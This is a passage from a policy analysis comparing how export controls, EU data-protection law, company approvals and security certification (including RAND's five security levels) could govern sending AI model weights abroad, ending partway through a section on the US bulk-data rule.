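Law firms and scholars disagree about whether the framework ended in May 2025. On 13 May, two days before exporters had to comply, BIS announced that it would publish a notice rescinding the rule, and told its enforcement officials to ignore the rule in the meantime. It promised a replacement "in the future", according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. But a press announcement doesn't repeal a regulation, and Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) noted that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in the summer of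 2026.

BIS planned to repeal the framework by the end of September 2026 but did not do so until 19 November, so it was law for 22 months. Any company that sent controlled weights to countries in the middle group without a licence after 15 May 2025 was relying on officials' promise not to enforce the framework.

Nothing has replaced the three groups. The November rule on remote access to chips does not control weights. The government now changes its treatment of countries one at a time. In July 2026 it eased exports to the United Arab Emirates, which the framework had placed in the middle group. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 uses a political criterion, proposing to export chips, models and software to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance".

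### Criteria, courts and speed

Politics also affects adequacy decisions. Brazil's decision was part of a wider trade partnership, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Commission has admitted considering political and economic factors. But the GDPR lists what the Commission must examine, and the courts have turned that list into a standard they can use to strike down its decisions. A government that wants approval can learn from the *Schrems* judgments what it would have to change.

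Brazil and Kenya show that a country can earn approval, or at least get as far as a negotiated text. The diffusion framework offered the middle group a higher chip limit in exchange for assurances, but it did not set out a procedure for joining the favoured list or any assurances that would have changed the policy on weights. Countries can move between American categories through diplomacy, as Cambodia did when it left the embargoed group in February 2026, after the State Department had removed it from the list of countries under an arms embargo. Other governments can learn little from that case about what they would have to do to move.

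The American approach is faster. BIS classified the whole world in a single rule after about a year of internal study, while the Commission has approved 16 countries and territories in more than 25 years. Export officials can also remove a country at short notice, which is useful if its government falls or its intelligence service is found to be stealing models.

Courts play almost no part in the American system. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from the general statute under which courts review federal agencies, so challengers are largely limited to constitutional claims and arguments that BIS exceeded its powers, like the one Legion LegalTech made about the Fable letter. In the EU, by contrast, courts have struck down two approvals of the United States after challenges by a single citizen.

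European judicial review can correct approvals that are too generous. Schrems could challenge the approval of the United States, but an excluded country has no comparable way to force the Commission to approve it. This suits model weights, because the effects of an overly generous approval can't be undone. It is less clear who would bring the case. The *Schrems* cases began with a person whose own data was being sent abroad, whereas people who would be harmed by a leaked model can't identify themselves in advance. In Latombe's case, the Commission disputed even the applicant's right to sue, and the General Court ruled on the merits without settling the point. A law on weights would probably have to name an independent body with the right to challenge approvals.

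Courts are also too slow to be the main protection. Safe Harbor lasted 15 years and the Privacy Shield four. When the Court struck them down, companies had to stop transferring data or find another legal basis, and the people concerned were better protected from then on. If a court annulled an approval for weights after four years, the files would have been abroad all that time, and any stolen copies would stay in circulation.

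### An adequacy test for weights, tried on Britain

An adequacy test for weights would have to limit the number of approved countries as well as assess each one. Each new country that holds a copy of the weights adds to the risk for everyone, whereas the Commission's approval of Brazil did not make European data in Japan less safe. A country with a 1 per cent chance a year of letting a dangerous model leak might look safe by itself. But if 18 such countries were approved and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one leak in three years would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42 per cent.

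The United Kingdom is a good test case because it was approved under both systems. The Commission considers its data protection adequate, and BIS put it on the favoured list in January 2025. The test below uses British law as it stood that month.

An approved country should control exports of the weights under its own law, so that a recipient there can't lawfully send them on to a buyer the first exporter would have refused. Britain had most of the law this requires. Its Export Control Order of 2008 covers electronic transfers of listed software and technology as well as physical shipments, but the British list had no entry for AI model weights. A company in London could therefore have sent them to most countries without a British licence, unless it knew, or the government had told it, that they were for weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses.

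**Onward transfer.** The United States claims authority over the re-export of controlled American items, so the London company would still have needed American permission. This requirement fills part of the legal gap but is hard to enforce, because American officials can't search a British office, and British officials had no British offence to investigate if the company ignored it. An adequacy decision for weights could require the approved country to make breaches of the original exporter's conditions an offence under its own law. Contracts could impose the same conditions, but a company can sue for damages only after a breach, when the file has already gone.

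Officials should have the power to enter a data centre, examine its access records and count the copies of a model's weights. British export officials inspect companies that hold certain licences, but a company needed no licence to export weights, so it would not have come to their attention. The UK's AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) had the technical expertise to test models, but relied on developers' cooperation and had no statutory right to enter premises.

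**Security of data centres.** The country should set binding security requirements and help operators resist foreign intelligence services, which few companies can do alone. In September 2024 the British government classed data centres as critical national infrastructure. This gave them more government support in an emergency but did not itself impose security duties. Britain's intelligence agencies are among the best in the world at detecting foreign spies, but an inspector who checked only the country's laws would miss this.

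Country approval is weakest here because security can differ more between two data centres in the same city than between the average data centres of two countries. A well-guarded site in São Paulo may be safer than a poorly guarded one in Manchester. The country test should therefore cover what a company can't provide for itself, such as criminal law, inspectors and counter-intelligence. A separate site inspection should cover locks, staff vetting and network design.

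The EU's top court struck down Safe Harbor and the Privacy Shield because of American surveillance law. The equivalent danger for model weights is that the host government takes a copy. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, for example, allows its agencies to obtain data secretly from computers under warrants that a minister issues and a judge approves. Whether that matters depends on who is exporting. The American government might not mind if British intelligence obtained an American company's model, but a French developer might object to having its own model taken. An approval could require the host government to promise not to take the weights, though outsiders would struggle to check whether it kept that promise.

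Britain would have failed this test in January 2025, mainly because its export law did not cover weights and its inspectors had no reason to look for them. Ministers could have added weights to the control list by order, so Parliament would not have needed to build a new system. The first exporter's government could have offered approval on condition that Britain made this change. It could also have set an expiry date and limited the approval to named sites, as the EU limits its American approval to participating companies. The United States would need to put weights back on its own control list before it could ask this of Britain, because BIS removed them in November 2026.

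## Approving companies

The security of files in a data centre depends mostly on the company that runs it, so a government may learn more by vetting the company than by vetting the country. European regulators approve corporate groups that want to send personal data to their own offices abroad. The American diffusion framework let approved companies buy more chips, and let companies from favoured countries keep controlled weights almost anywhere. The Chinese draft would give developers automatic licences to install restricted models on their own clouds abroad.

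### What binding corporate rules contain

A group with offices in forty countries may want to send customer records to all of them, including those without an adequacy decision. It can do so under binding corporate rules, once a regulator has approved them. Article 47 of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) sets out what the rules must contain. They must bind every company in the group and its employees, and the people described in the data must be able to enforce them. The group has to state which data it will send, for what purpose and to which countries. It also has to commit to:

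- limits on how its companies use and store the data, and on passing it to anyone outside the group
- training for staff who handle the data, and a procedure for complaints
- audits, with results that go to the parent company's board and to the regulator on request
- telling the regulator about any foreign law likely to seriously undermine the rules

A group company in the EU must accept liability for breaches by group members elsewhere. If the group's Manila office leaks a Lyon customer's records, the customer can claim compensation from the group's French company unless that company proves that the Manila office was not responsible. On the application form in the EDPB's *Recommendations 1/2022 on the Application for Approval* (2022), the liable company confirms that it could pay such claims and explains how.

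### Two years for approval

The EDPB (2025) describes how authorities handle a company group's application. The group proposes a lead authority, normally the one in the country where it has its European headquarters. The other authorities then have two to four weeks to object. The lead authority works through drafts with the group, then sends the result to one or two other authorities, which have a month to respond. After further revisions, all the European authorities have a month to comment. An authority that doesn't respond is treated as agreeing.

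The EDPB then gives an opinion on the lead authority's draft decision. The opinion is not binding, but if the lead authority refuses to follow it, the EDPB can settle the matter with a binding decision. After approval, the group can use its rules for transfers from every member state without asking any other authority.

The whole process takes 18 to 24 months on average, according to *When and how to submit your BCRs project* (2025) by CNIL, the French data-protection authority. The European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) counted 80 favourable EDPB opinions in the six years since the GDPR took effect, or about 13 a year. Companies told the Commission that the long and complex procedure keeps others from applying.

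In October 2026 the register in the EDPB's *Binding Corporate Rules* had 253 entries, including approvals from before the GDPR. It covers fewer than 253 groups, because a group needs one approval for data it handles for its own purposes and another for data it processes for customers. The consultancy Accenture, for example, appears twice. Many of the others are household names or large industrial companies, such as Airbus and ABB.

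### Clauses that bind one recipient at a time

A company that can't wait two years can use standard contractual clauses. The European Commission wrote them, so a company that adopts them unchanged needs no regulator's approval. The Commission reports that they are by far the most widely used transfer tool.

The clauses bind only the companies that sign them. Ten subsidiaries that all exchange data with one another form 45 pairs, and one set of binding corporate rules covers every pair. The current clauses reduce this advantage by making it easier for several companies to sign the same contract.

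For model weights, who checks the promises would matter more. Regulators read a group's corporate rules before the first transfer, but they may never see a company's clauses unless somebody complains. But a company can use the clauses with any recipient, including a hosting firm outside its group.

### Validated end users and the exception for weights

The closest American counterpart to an approved group is the validated end user. The Bureau of Industry and Security extended this status to data centres in October 2024, and three months later the diffusion framework divided it into two kinds.

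Universal validated end users had to have their headquarters in the United States or one of the 18 other favoured countries. With a single approval, such a company could fill data centres with advanced American chips anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo. It had to give BIS 180 days' notice before sending chips to a new site. BIS also limited where the company could put its computing power:

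- no more than 25 per cent of its total outside the favoured countries
- no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside them
- for American companies, no more than 50 per cent outside the United States

Companies from any country except Macau and the embargoed countries could become national validated end users. Each company had a limit on the chips it could receive per country, which rose from about 40,000 Nvidia H100s in early 2025 to about 320,000 in 2027. BIS meant these limits to keep a company's clusters about a year behind those needed for the most advanced models. Even so, one approved company could eventually have owned more than six times the 50,000 H100s that its whole country could receive under ordinary licences.

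Both kinds of approval were for chips. For weights, BIS created a licence exception, a standing permission that exporters can use without applying. It let companies from favoured countries keep controlled weights in most other countries, provided the exporter ensured that the recipient had certain security measures in place. BIS gave companies until January 2026 to comply with those measures, eight months after the licence requirement was due to apply.

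An American company that wanted to build a large data centre in Warsaw had to go through what BIS called "an intensive application process" for the chips, but could decide for itself whether the building was secure enough to hold the weights. That is odd, because BIS thought weights were more likely than chips to end up in the wrong hands. A developer has a strong reason to guard its own model, which may be the most valuable thing it owns, but less reason to guard against harm to other people, since it would suffer only part of the damage.

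BIS also waived the deemed-export licence for foreign staff of companies headquartered in favoured countries, so a Chinese citizen employed by an American developer could have handled controlled weights without a licence. In June 2026 the Commerce Department at first applied its licence requirement for Mythos 5 to Anthropic's foreign employees, then exempted them.

### China's automatic licence

The automatic licence for a developer's own overseas cloud is similar to one for technology exports to computing centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad. China's commerce ministry, 商务部, says exporters with automatic licences can in effect export as soon as they report.

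The ministry presumably trusts these arrangements because the developer keeps control of the weights. In its published answers, the ministry doesn't mention vetting the company or inspecting the site. It also doesn't specify there whether a cloud counts as the developer's own if its servers are in a rented space secured by the landlord's guards.

An automatic licence is unlikely to stop an export, but it gives the government a record of where the copies are. If a model later turns up somewhere it shouldn't be, investigators at least have a list of sites to start with.

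### One developer and two data centres

Suppose an American developer has trained a closed model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. It wants to keep one copy in its own data centre near Tokyo and another in an Emirati partner's data centre in Abu Dhabi. The developer's Irish subsidiary will send the files, and the GDPR applies to them because the model can complete some private telephone numbers.

The table shows what each set of rules requires, using the diffusion framework as BIS wrote it. BIS repealed the framework in November 2026, so the developer can generally send the weights to either site without an American licence. The last row replaces the American developer with a Chinese one that has a restricted model.

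| Rules | Own data centre in Japan | Partner's data centre in Abu Dhabi |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Allowed under Japan's adequacy decision | Standard contractual clauses and a check of Emirati law |
| Diffusion framework | Licence exception | Presumption of denial if the partner receives the weights; licence exception if the developer keeps them on its own servers |
| Chinese draft | Automatic licence | Ordinary licence, unless the ministry considers the risk controllable |

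Under the GDPR, the developer doesn't need company approval for Japan, because the Commission has approved the country. It has not approved the United Arab Emirates. The developer's own binding corporate rules wouldn't help there, since the partner is outside its group. Article 47 also allows such rules for businesses "engaged in a joint economic activity", but renting servers from a company probably doesn't amount to that.

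If the partner belongs to a group with a company in Europe, that group might have its own approved rules for customers' data. The Irish subsidiary could then give the file to the group's European company, which would send it to Abu Dhabi under those rules. Otherwise, the developer would use standard contractual clauses.

Under the diffusion framework, whether the exception covers weights sent to Abu Dhabi depends on who receives them, even though the weights can be stored in the same building either way. If the partner receives them, the exception is unavailable because the partner is headquartered in the Emirates. If the developer rents space there and runs its own servers, the recipient is an American company, and the exception appears to apply.

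The developer would also need chips in Abu Dhabi. If it owned them and the partner operated them, both companies would need validated status. If the partner provided only the building and its security, the developer would have to name the partner in the application unless it could vouch for those arrangements itself, and BIS could ask the partner for written assurances.

If the developer's group owned the equivalent of 400,000 H100s in total (an illustrative figure), it could put up to 200,000 outside the United States. Up to 100,000 of those could be outside the favoured countries, including up to 28,000 in the Emirates. The Tokyo site would count only towards the 200,000 limit.

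These limits would do little to contain the model. Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 H100s, which is 0.008 per cent of this developer's total, so the developer could keep a working copy of a similar model in every permitted country without approaching any of the limits. The limits do restrict how much computing power a company can build up in one place. That restriction is loose too, since 28,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 103 days if each performed 400 trillion useful operations a second.

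### A company with something to lose

A large advantage of approving companies is that officials know whom to audit and punish. A group with binding corporate rules has promised to show regulators its audit results and has named a European company to pay for breaches. Regulators do use their power over such companies. By the European Commission's count in 2024, they had issued about €4.2 billion in GDPR fines, including €2.8 billion in Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters.

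BIS would have had even more leverage over validated end users. A cloud company that lost its status could no longer use it to buy chips, and without new chips it would soon fall behind its competitors. That threat would not deter a shell company set up to obtain one shipment, because it does not need to buy chips again.

Punishing companies works best against carelessness and does less to protect a careful company from a foreign intelligence service. A company also can't lose more than it owns, even if a stolen model does far more damage. Compensation suits personal data better than weights, because the victims of a data leak can be identified and paid, while a cyber attack that uses a leaked model might be impossible to trace to the leak. For weights, auditing companies before anything goes wrong is therefore more useful than holding them liable afterwards.

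Company approval favours large firms because they can afford the process. A start-up with thirty employees can't easily spend two years negotiating with regulators, and the register of binding corporate rules suggests that few small companies try. The American limits also favoured large firms. A company with 4 million H100s could have put 280,000 of them in the Emirates, while one with 40,000 could have put only 2,800 there.

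The best reply is that very few companies should hold the weights of a dangerous model. A start-up that can't afford to apply for approval probably can't afford to protect the weights from professional spies, and it can still build products through hosted access. This argument is convincing for the most dangerous models, provided that the approval process tests security rather than skill at paperwork. It is much less convincing for ordinary models, because the same process would protect large companies from competition without making anyone safer.

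**Headquarters.** The location of a company's headquarters is weak evidence of who controls a particular site. An American company may own servers in Abu Dhabi, for example, while local technicians maintain them and a local landlord holds the keys. BIS nevertheless had a good reason to consider headquarters, because Chinese companies had reportedly bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries without restrictions. It would have missed those purchases if it had looked only at the buyer's location.

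BIS could reply that it didn't rely on a company's headquarters alone. Validated end users had to disclose their sites and the other companies involved, and a separate operator needed its own approval. This answers the objection for chips but not for weights, because exporters could use the exception for weights without telling BIS who else had access to the site. BIS could have fixed this by requiring the same disclosures before an exporter sent weights to a site outside the favoured countries.

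A company's promises can't bind the government of the country where its servers are located. European regulators acknowledge this. When they approve binding corporate rules, they don't examine the law of each destination country. According to the EDPB, the exporter must still check that law and suspend transfers where necessary, as it must under standard contractual clauses. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign order to hand over personal data has force in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement. That gives a company a legal reason to refuse, but it won't stop police who already have physical access to the servers.

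A company can still decide where to keep its weights, and it could store only encrypted backups in risky places. An approved company can also promise to tell its home government as soon as a host government demands the weights. These precautions are useful, but a warning may come too late or not at all, because the host could forbid the company to give one or recruit an employee without the company's knowledge.

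Suspending transfers protects personal data that hasn't left yet, but a government that has copied a model's weights can keep using them without another transfer. Company approval therefore can't replace an assessment of the host country. The diffusion framework allowed American companies to take controlled weights to most of the world, including countries whose governments BIS had not found to have adequate measures against diversion. Requiring approval of both the company and the country would have been safer, although the developer in this example would have had to keep its weights out of Abu Dhabi until the Emirates qualified.

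## Certification and security standards

Thieves may be able to steal model weights from a particular data centre even if the country has good laws and the company makes sincere promises. An auditor could test the site before the weights arrive and certify it if it passes. Data-protection law already accepts certification as a ground for sending data abroad, and security researchers have worked out much of what an auditor would have to test before certifying a site to hold weights.

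### Europe's certificate for recipients abroad

Article 42 of the GDPR provides for certification schemes. Under Article 46, a company can send personal data to a certified recipient in a country without an adequacy decision if the recipient also makes binding commitments. This route was "all theoretical" until April 2026, according to the law firm InfoLawGroup's *Europe Just Activated a New Tool for Cross-Border Data Transfers* (2026). The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 15/2026 on the Europrivacy certification criteria* (2026) then approved the Europrivacy scheme for transfers, almost eight years after the GDPR took effect.

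Suppose a hosting firm in Nairobi wants a certificate so that it can receive data from French customers. It applies to a certification body, which must be accredited. The body first checks whether Kenyan law would prevent the firm from keeping its commitments, and if so, ends the assessment. Otherwise, an auditor examines how the firm will handle and secure the data. No data may arrive before the firm has its certificate, so the auditor can run some tests with fake data and repeat them at the next audit, when the firm has real data.

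The certificate covers particular operations, not the whole company. Each French customer must therefore check that the certificate is valid and covers the planned transfer. The customer must also sign a contract in which the firm agrees to accept inspections by European authorities and to return or delete the data if it loses the certificate.

InfoLawGroup expects most companies to keep using standard contractual clauses, which cost nothing upfront. It thinks a certificate will appeal mainly to firms that receive a lot of data from many European partners. A certificate would also appeal to a cloud company that held weights for several developers, since one thorough audit could replace several superficial ones.

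Testing with fake data would also work well for weights, since testers could put a dummy file of the right size on the servers and try to steal it. A firm's promise to delete is less useful, because nobody can confirm that it has deleted every copy. A further weakness is that the EDPB approved Europrivacy's criteria but not the methods auditors use to check them, so lenient and strict auditors could reach different results.

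### The Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules

The Global CBPR Forum, founded in 2022, runs a looser certification system that developed largely around the Pacific. By mid-2025 the forum had nine members: Australia, Canada, Japan, Mexico, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States. The Dubai International Financial Centre, a business district with its own data-protection law, has since become the tenth. Several other jurisdictions, including the United Kingdom and Nigeria, are associates.

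The system started in June 2025 with about 100 certified companies, covering more than 2,000 entities. According to the Global CBPR Forum's *Global Forum Assembly (GFA) Chair Annual Report* (2026), the number of companies grew by 30 per cent in the first nine months, which would bring it to about 130. Japan, Singapore, Bermuda and the Dubai centre accept the certificate as a legal ground for transfers. The EU does not, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that countries with EU adequacy decisions, such as Canada and Japan, have also joined because the system is more flexible.

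Organisations called accountability agents assess the companies. In Singapore and South Korea, the first agents the Global CBPR Forum approved were government agencies. Companies in the United States can choose among the five agents listed there in the Forum's *Accountability Agents*: BBB National Programs, NCC Group, Schellman, TRUSTe and VeraSafe.

### False claims and skipped checks

The United States has a long and rather poor record with privacy certificates. Under Safe Harbor and the Privacy Shield, the two transatlantic arrangements that the EU's top court struck down, companies certified themselves by declaring to the Commerce Department that they followed the privacy principles. Many claimed a certification that had lapsed or they had never obtained. In 2013 the consultancy Galexia counted 427 companies making false claims about Safe Harbor.

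The Federal Trade Commission brought 39 cases in total under Safe Harbor, and about 20 under the Privacy Shield by the end of 2019. Most concerned false claims of membership, which are easy to prove because an official only has to compare a company's website with the public list. The commission seldom tried to establish whether companies on the list kept their promises, which was much harder.

Companies that paid an outside certifier were not always checked. TRUSTe, one of the five American agents in the current system, told the public for years that it rechecked every company it certified annually. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission charged that TRUSTe had skipped the check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe settled for $200,000, or less than $200 for each missed check. In 2017 it paid New York State another $100,000 over its certification of children's websites.

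Those settlements show that a certifier can neglect its checks for six years before a regulator acts, and that the penalty can be smaller than the money it saved by skipping them. They don't show that TRUSTe does poor work now. Late checks are more dangerous for model security than for privacy policies, where they may do no harm, because a spy could use a year without checks to copy a model.

### RAND's five security levels

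A certificate for weights would need a standard to test against. Most proposals start from a study by RAND (2024), an American research organisation. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the study, including security staff from AI developers and government. The study identified 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. RAND also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers that each should be able to stop.

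| Level | Attackers it should stop in most cases | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic precautions |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | All copies on a few monitored systems |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying difficult; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data; encryption of weights in use; four layers |
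| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone with access; eight layers |

Layered security helps because an attacker has to get through every layer. A spy with a 50 per cent chance of defeating each one would get through two layers 25 per cent of the time, four about 6 per cent and eight about 0.4 per cent. This assumes that the layers fail independently. An administrator with the right passwords might get past several at once, which is why RAND also wants companies to restrict who can access the weights.

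Limiting the rate of outgoing data makes model weights slow to steal because the files are so large. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so if the hardware let out only 10 kilobytes a second, copying them would take nearly five years. But a popular hosted model has to send answers to its users. A service producing a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, needs 4 megabytes a second, and at that rate a thief could copy the same files in four and a half days. Some of RAND's experts considered the measure extremely useful and inexpensive, while others thought it would be ineffective and would seriously hamper legitimate use.

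RAND tied several of its security levels (SLs) to existing standards, which certifiers could build on. SL3 includes NIST SP 800-171, the US rules for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. SL4 includes FedRAMP High, the strictest standard for cloud services that US agencies use. SL5 requires protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence.

However, the experts disagreed about SL4 and SL5, though they largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2. Their opinions on the higher levels ranged from thinking that the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker to thinking that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. An auditor could certify that a site had every measure on the SL4 list, but experts would still disagree about which attackers those measures would stop.

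A certificate would also have to cover every copy of a model. RAND warns that strong protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere, and that a thief can take a less secure copy. If a developer keeps copies of a model at a site with excellent security in Tokyo and one with mediocre security in Abu Dhabi, the model is only as secure as the Abu Dhabi site, so a certifier should judge the developer by its worst site and not by the average.

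### A draft standard for the highest level

RAND's study concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible". The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, wants to make it possible by 2028 or 2029 and published a first draft of its requirements in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attack comparable to 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, using methods well ahead of anything publicly known.

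The draft would keep the most sensitive models on a network with no connection to the outside world. Any system on that network that handles the weights would sit in an enclave contained within a single building. A physical limit on the enclave's connections would prevent anyone from sending the weights out over them, even if the other defences failed. Staff would have to carry a copy on an encrypted drive to move it to another site.

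Such a standard would allow very few exports. A developer could fly a drive to a second secure building abroad but could not serve foreign customers from there over the internet. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a developer that uses its best model internally to automate AI research. Anyone hosting a model for the public in another country would have to accept a lower security level.

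Two gaps in the draft matter particularly for sites abroad. AI chipmakers sell features that protect a model while it runs, but they design them without considering attackers who can physically tamper with the chip, who could include a host government or a landlord's technician. The draft also leaves open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough alone or need help from the state. An American developer might get that help for staff at home, but probably not for local technicians in Abu Dhabi.

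Securing model weights doesn't protect the knowledge of how to make them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the five security levels to research methods and design know-how, some of which an employee could pass on in a short conversation. A certificate for weights would not prevent this, and a rival with the know-how could train its own model.

### What governments and developers have asked for

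The diffusion framework made security a legal condition for keeping controlled weights abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted the weights of the most advanced American models held in other countries "only under stringent security conditions", and licensing officers were to consider what security the recipient had agreed to. Under the licence exception, however, exporters could judge without an outside certifier whether a recipient met the conditions. BIS never enforced these conditions, so there is no evidence of how well they would have worked.

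The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary and less specific. Signatories that develop the most capable models must state which attackers their security is meant to stop. These must include insiders and non-state outsiders, but each developer judges which others to expect. The code exempts a model from its security commitment if anyone can download a more capable one. The diffusion framework has a similar exemption for closed models, but it compares the compute used to train the models instead of their capabilities.

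Some developers have set themselves more precise targets. In 2025 Google DeepMind's safety framework recommended security broadly in line with SL2 for models that could give significant help with cyber attacks or weapons of mass destruction, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could accelerate or automate AI research. The SL2 target is surprisingly low, because a model that could help someone make a pathogen would have little protection against a disgruntled engineer. RAND states that SL2 does not cover insiders, and calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

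Anthropic introduced a stricter security standard when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It reported more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. The standard was meant to protect against criminals and other non-state attackers. Just before the release, Anthropic narrowed it to exclude sophisticated insiders, so the company appears to have promised less protection than SL3. The change may have been reasonable, but Anthropic could not have made it alone under an outside certifier.

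In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker notes that developers' current security levels are not public. The speaker adds that weights sometimes still end up on researchers' laptops, which would violate even SL2's requirement to keep all copies on a few controlled systems.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. It concludes that AI developers, governments and large companies have not yet adopted systematic security practices. The participants ranked protocols for auditing AI companies as the field's seventh most important priority. A government that wanted to require certificates for model weights now would therefore have to develop much of the audit first.

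### Two leaks by people who had permission

The known leaks of leading models involved no sophisticated hacking. RAND counts one definite case and one debatable one. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to individually approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. In January 2024 a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it.

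In both cases the developer had chosen the recipients, and requiring a licence would probably not have prevented the leaks. A licensing officer might well have approved the same university researchers and the same customer, because nothing about them suggested danger. The leaks happened because the recipients received files they could copy.

A security standard could have prevented the LLaMA leak. At SL3, even authorised users work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. The researchers Meta gave access to could have run and studied LLaMA on a controlled server without having a file to post. A licence determines who receives the weights. The best argument for certification as a defence against theft is that it can require those recipients to guard the weights in a way that doesn't depend on everyone with access being honest.

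However, two leaks are weak evidence about theft in general. Posting a model online makes the leak public, whereas an intelligence service that copied one would keep quiet. The public record therefore overstates the share of losses caused by careless recipients and gives almost no evidence of how often states succeed in stealing models.

### Who pays the auditor

When a company pays for its own audit, the certifier has an incentive to pass it in order to keep the customer. The SL5 draft doesn't require an outsider to approve the building, since the company's own chief security officer or a site security manager does so. The draft's contributors include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, who know the systems better than almost anyone but would also have to follow the rules.

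People who recommend audits often also sell them. Three employees of Irregular, which audits AI developers, co-wrote *AI Security Priorities*, and Gekker and colleagues disclose that their recommendations could expand the company's market. RAND had independent reviewers check the work with this conflict of interest in mind. The recommendations may well be right, but a government should not leave the design of a compulsory audit to the companies that would profit from it.

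A government agency could do the certifying itself, as in Singapore's privacy system, or it could assign auditors to companies and collect the fees centrally. Either would weaken the certifier's incentive to be lenient. People good enough to attack a leading developer's defences are hard to find, because the developers are trying to hire them too. Every audit also creates a risk, since a detailed report on a site's weaknesses would be very useful to a thief. It makes sense to have few auditors and to vet them as strictly as the staff they inspect.

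### When the certificate is out of date

A certificate describes a site on the day of the audit, but attackers keep looking for new methods. Privacy certification standards change slowly by comparison, and attackers could exploit a newly discovered software flaw many times before an update takes effect. The Global CBPR Forum announced in May 2025 that it would update its requirements, and the new version, which raises their number from 50 to 57, takes effect in April 2027.

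A standard for weights could avoid some of this delay by specifying results as well as security measures. For example, it might require a skilled team to try to steal a dummy file several times a year, using current methods. The site would lose its certificate if the team succeeded. RAND's SL4 already includes regular attempts to extract the weights. Such tests are expensive, but only a few sites in the world would need them.

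Losing the certificate also has to affect files already at the site. Europrivacy's system requires a hosting firm to return or delete personal data, but a dishonest firm could pretend to do so. With model weights, the developer could keep the decryption key in its home country and release it, for short periods, only to chips that pass a security check. If the site lost its certificate, the developer would stop releasing the key, leaving the firm with an encrypted file unless it had already found a way to extract the weights from the running chips.

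Certification gives little assurance against a determined state. RAND claims only that a system at SL5, its highest security level, "could plausibly" stop most top-priority operations by the strongest states, and no developer could reach that level in 2024. Barnett and colleagues say the technology for securing weights needs significant further effort before it works in practice. Until that changes, certificates are most useful for models that criminals, careless partners or disgruntled employees might leak. If the main worry is theft by a major intelligence service, keeping the weights at home is safer, because even a well-audited site abroad gives that service another place to attack.

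## Data laws written for national security

A certified data centre may keep its files secure and still belong to a company that answers to a hostile government. The United States and China have both written data laws to protect national security. These laws combine the contracts and audits of data-protection law with the aims of export control, so they are the closest existing model for a rule on weights.

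### The American bulk-data rule

The United States traditionally opposed controls on data transfers, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. President Biden changed course with an executive order in February 2024. The Department of Justice's rule implementing the order, *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), took effect on 8 April 2025. *Data Security*, the department's overview of the programme, describes the restrictions as "effectively export controls".

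The rule targets ordinary purchases. In 2023, researchers at Duke University posed as foreign buyers and bought records on nearly 30,000 members of the US armed forces, including home addresses and health conditions, for 12 to 32 cents each. According to Licata's *Closing the Front Door* (2026), nobody broke the law. Licata, a former Justice Department official who helped run the programme, writes that its design draws on Treasury sanctions and Commerce Department export controls.

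The attorney general names the "countries of concern", with the agreement of the secretaries of state and commerce. The test, set out in the eCFR's *Determination of Countries of Concern*, is whether a government has seriously harmed US security and is likely to exploit the data. The six countries on the list are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela.

The Department of Justice's *Access To U.S. Sensitive Personal Data And Government-Related Data* restricts dealings with "covered persons" as well as with those governments. Covered persons include companies based in the six countries, foreign companies at least half owned from those countries, foreigners who live there, and foreign employees of those companies and governments. Citizenship alone doesn't make someone a covered person. A Chinese citizen in California, for example, counts as a US person. The deemed-export rule instead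 goes by citizenship or permanent residency.

The rule applies once a company's dealings with the same foreign party over 12 months involve the genomes of more than 100 Americans or the health records of more than 10,000. It applies even if the company removes names or encrypts the files. The GDPR, however, does not restrict transfers of truly anonymous data. Licata defends the stricter approach by citing a 2019 *New York Times* investigation, in which reporters used supposedly anonymous location data to follow a Secret Service agent and work out where the president had been.

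What a company may do depends on the type of deal:

- It may not sell or license bulk data to a covered person.
- It may give a covered supplier, employee or investor access if it meets federal security requirements.
- It may not give any of them access to bulk genomic data, whatever the security.
- It may sell to other foreign buyers if the contract forbids them to resell the data to a covered person or a country of concern. It must report a known or suspected breach within 14 days.

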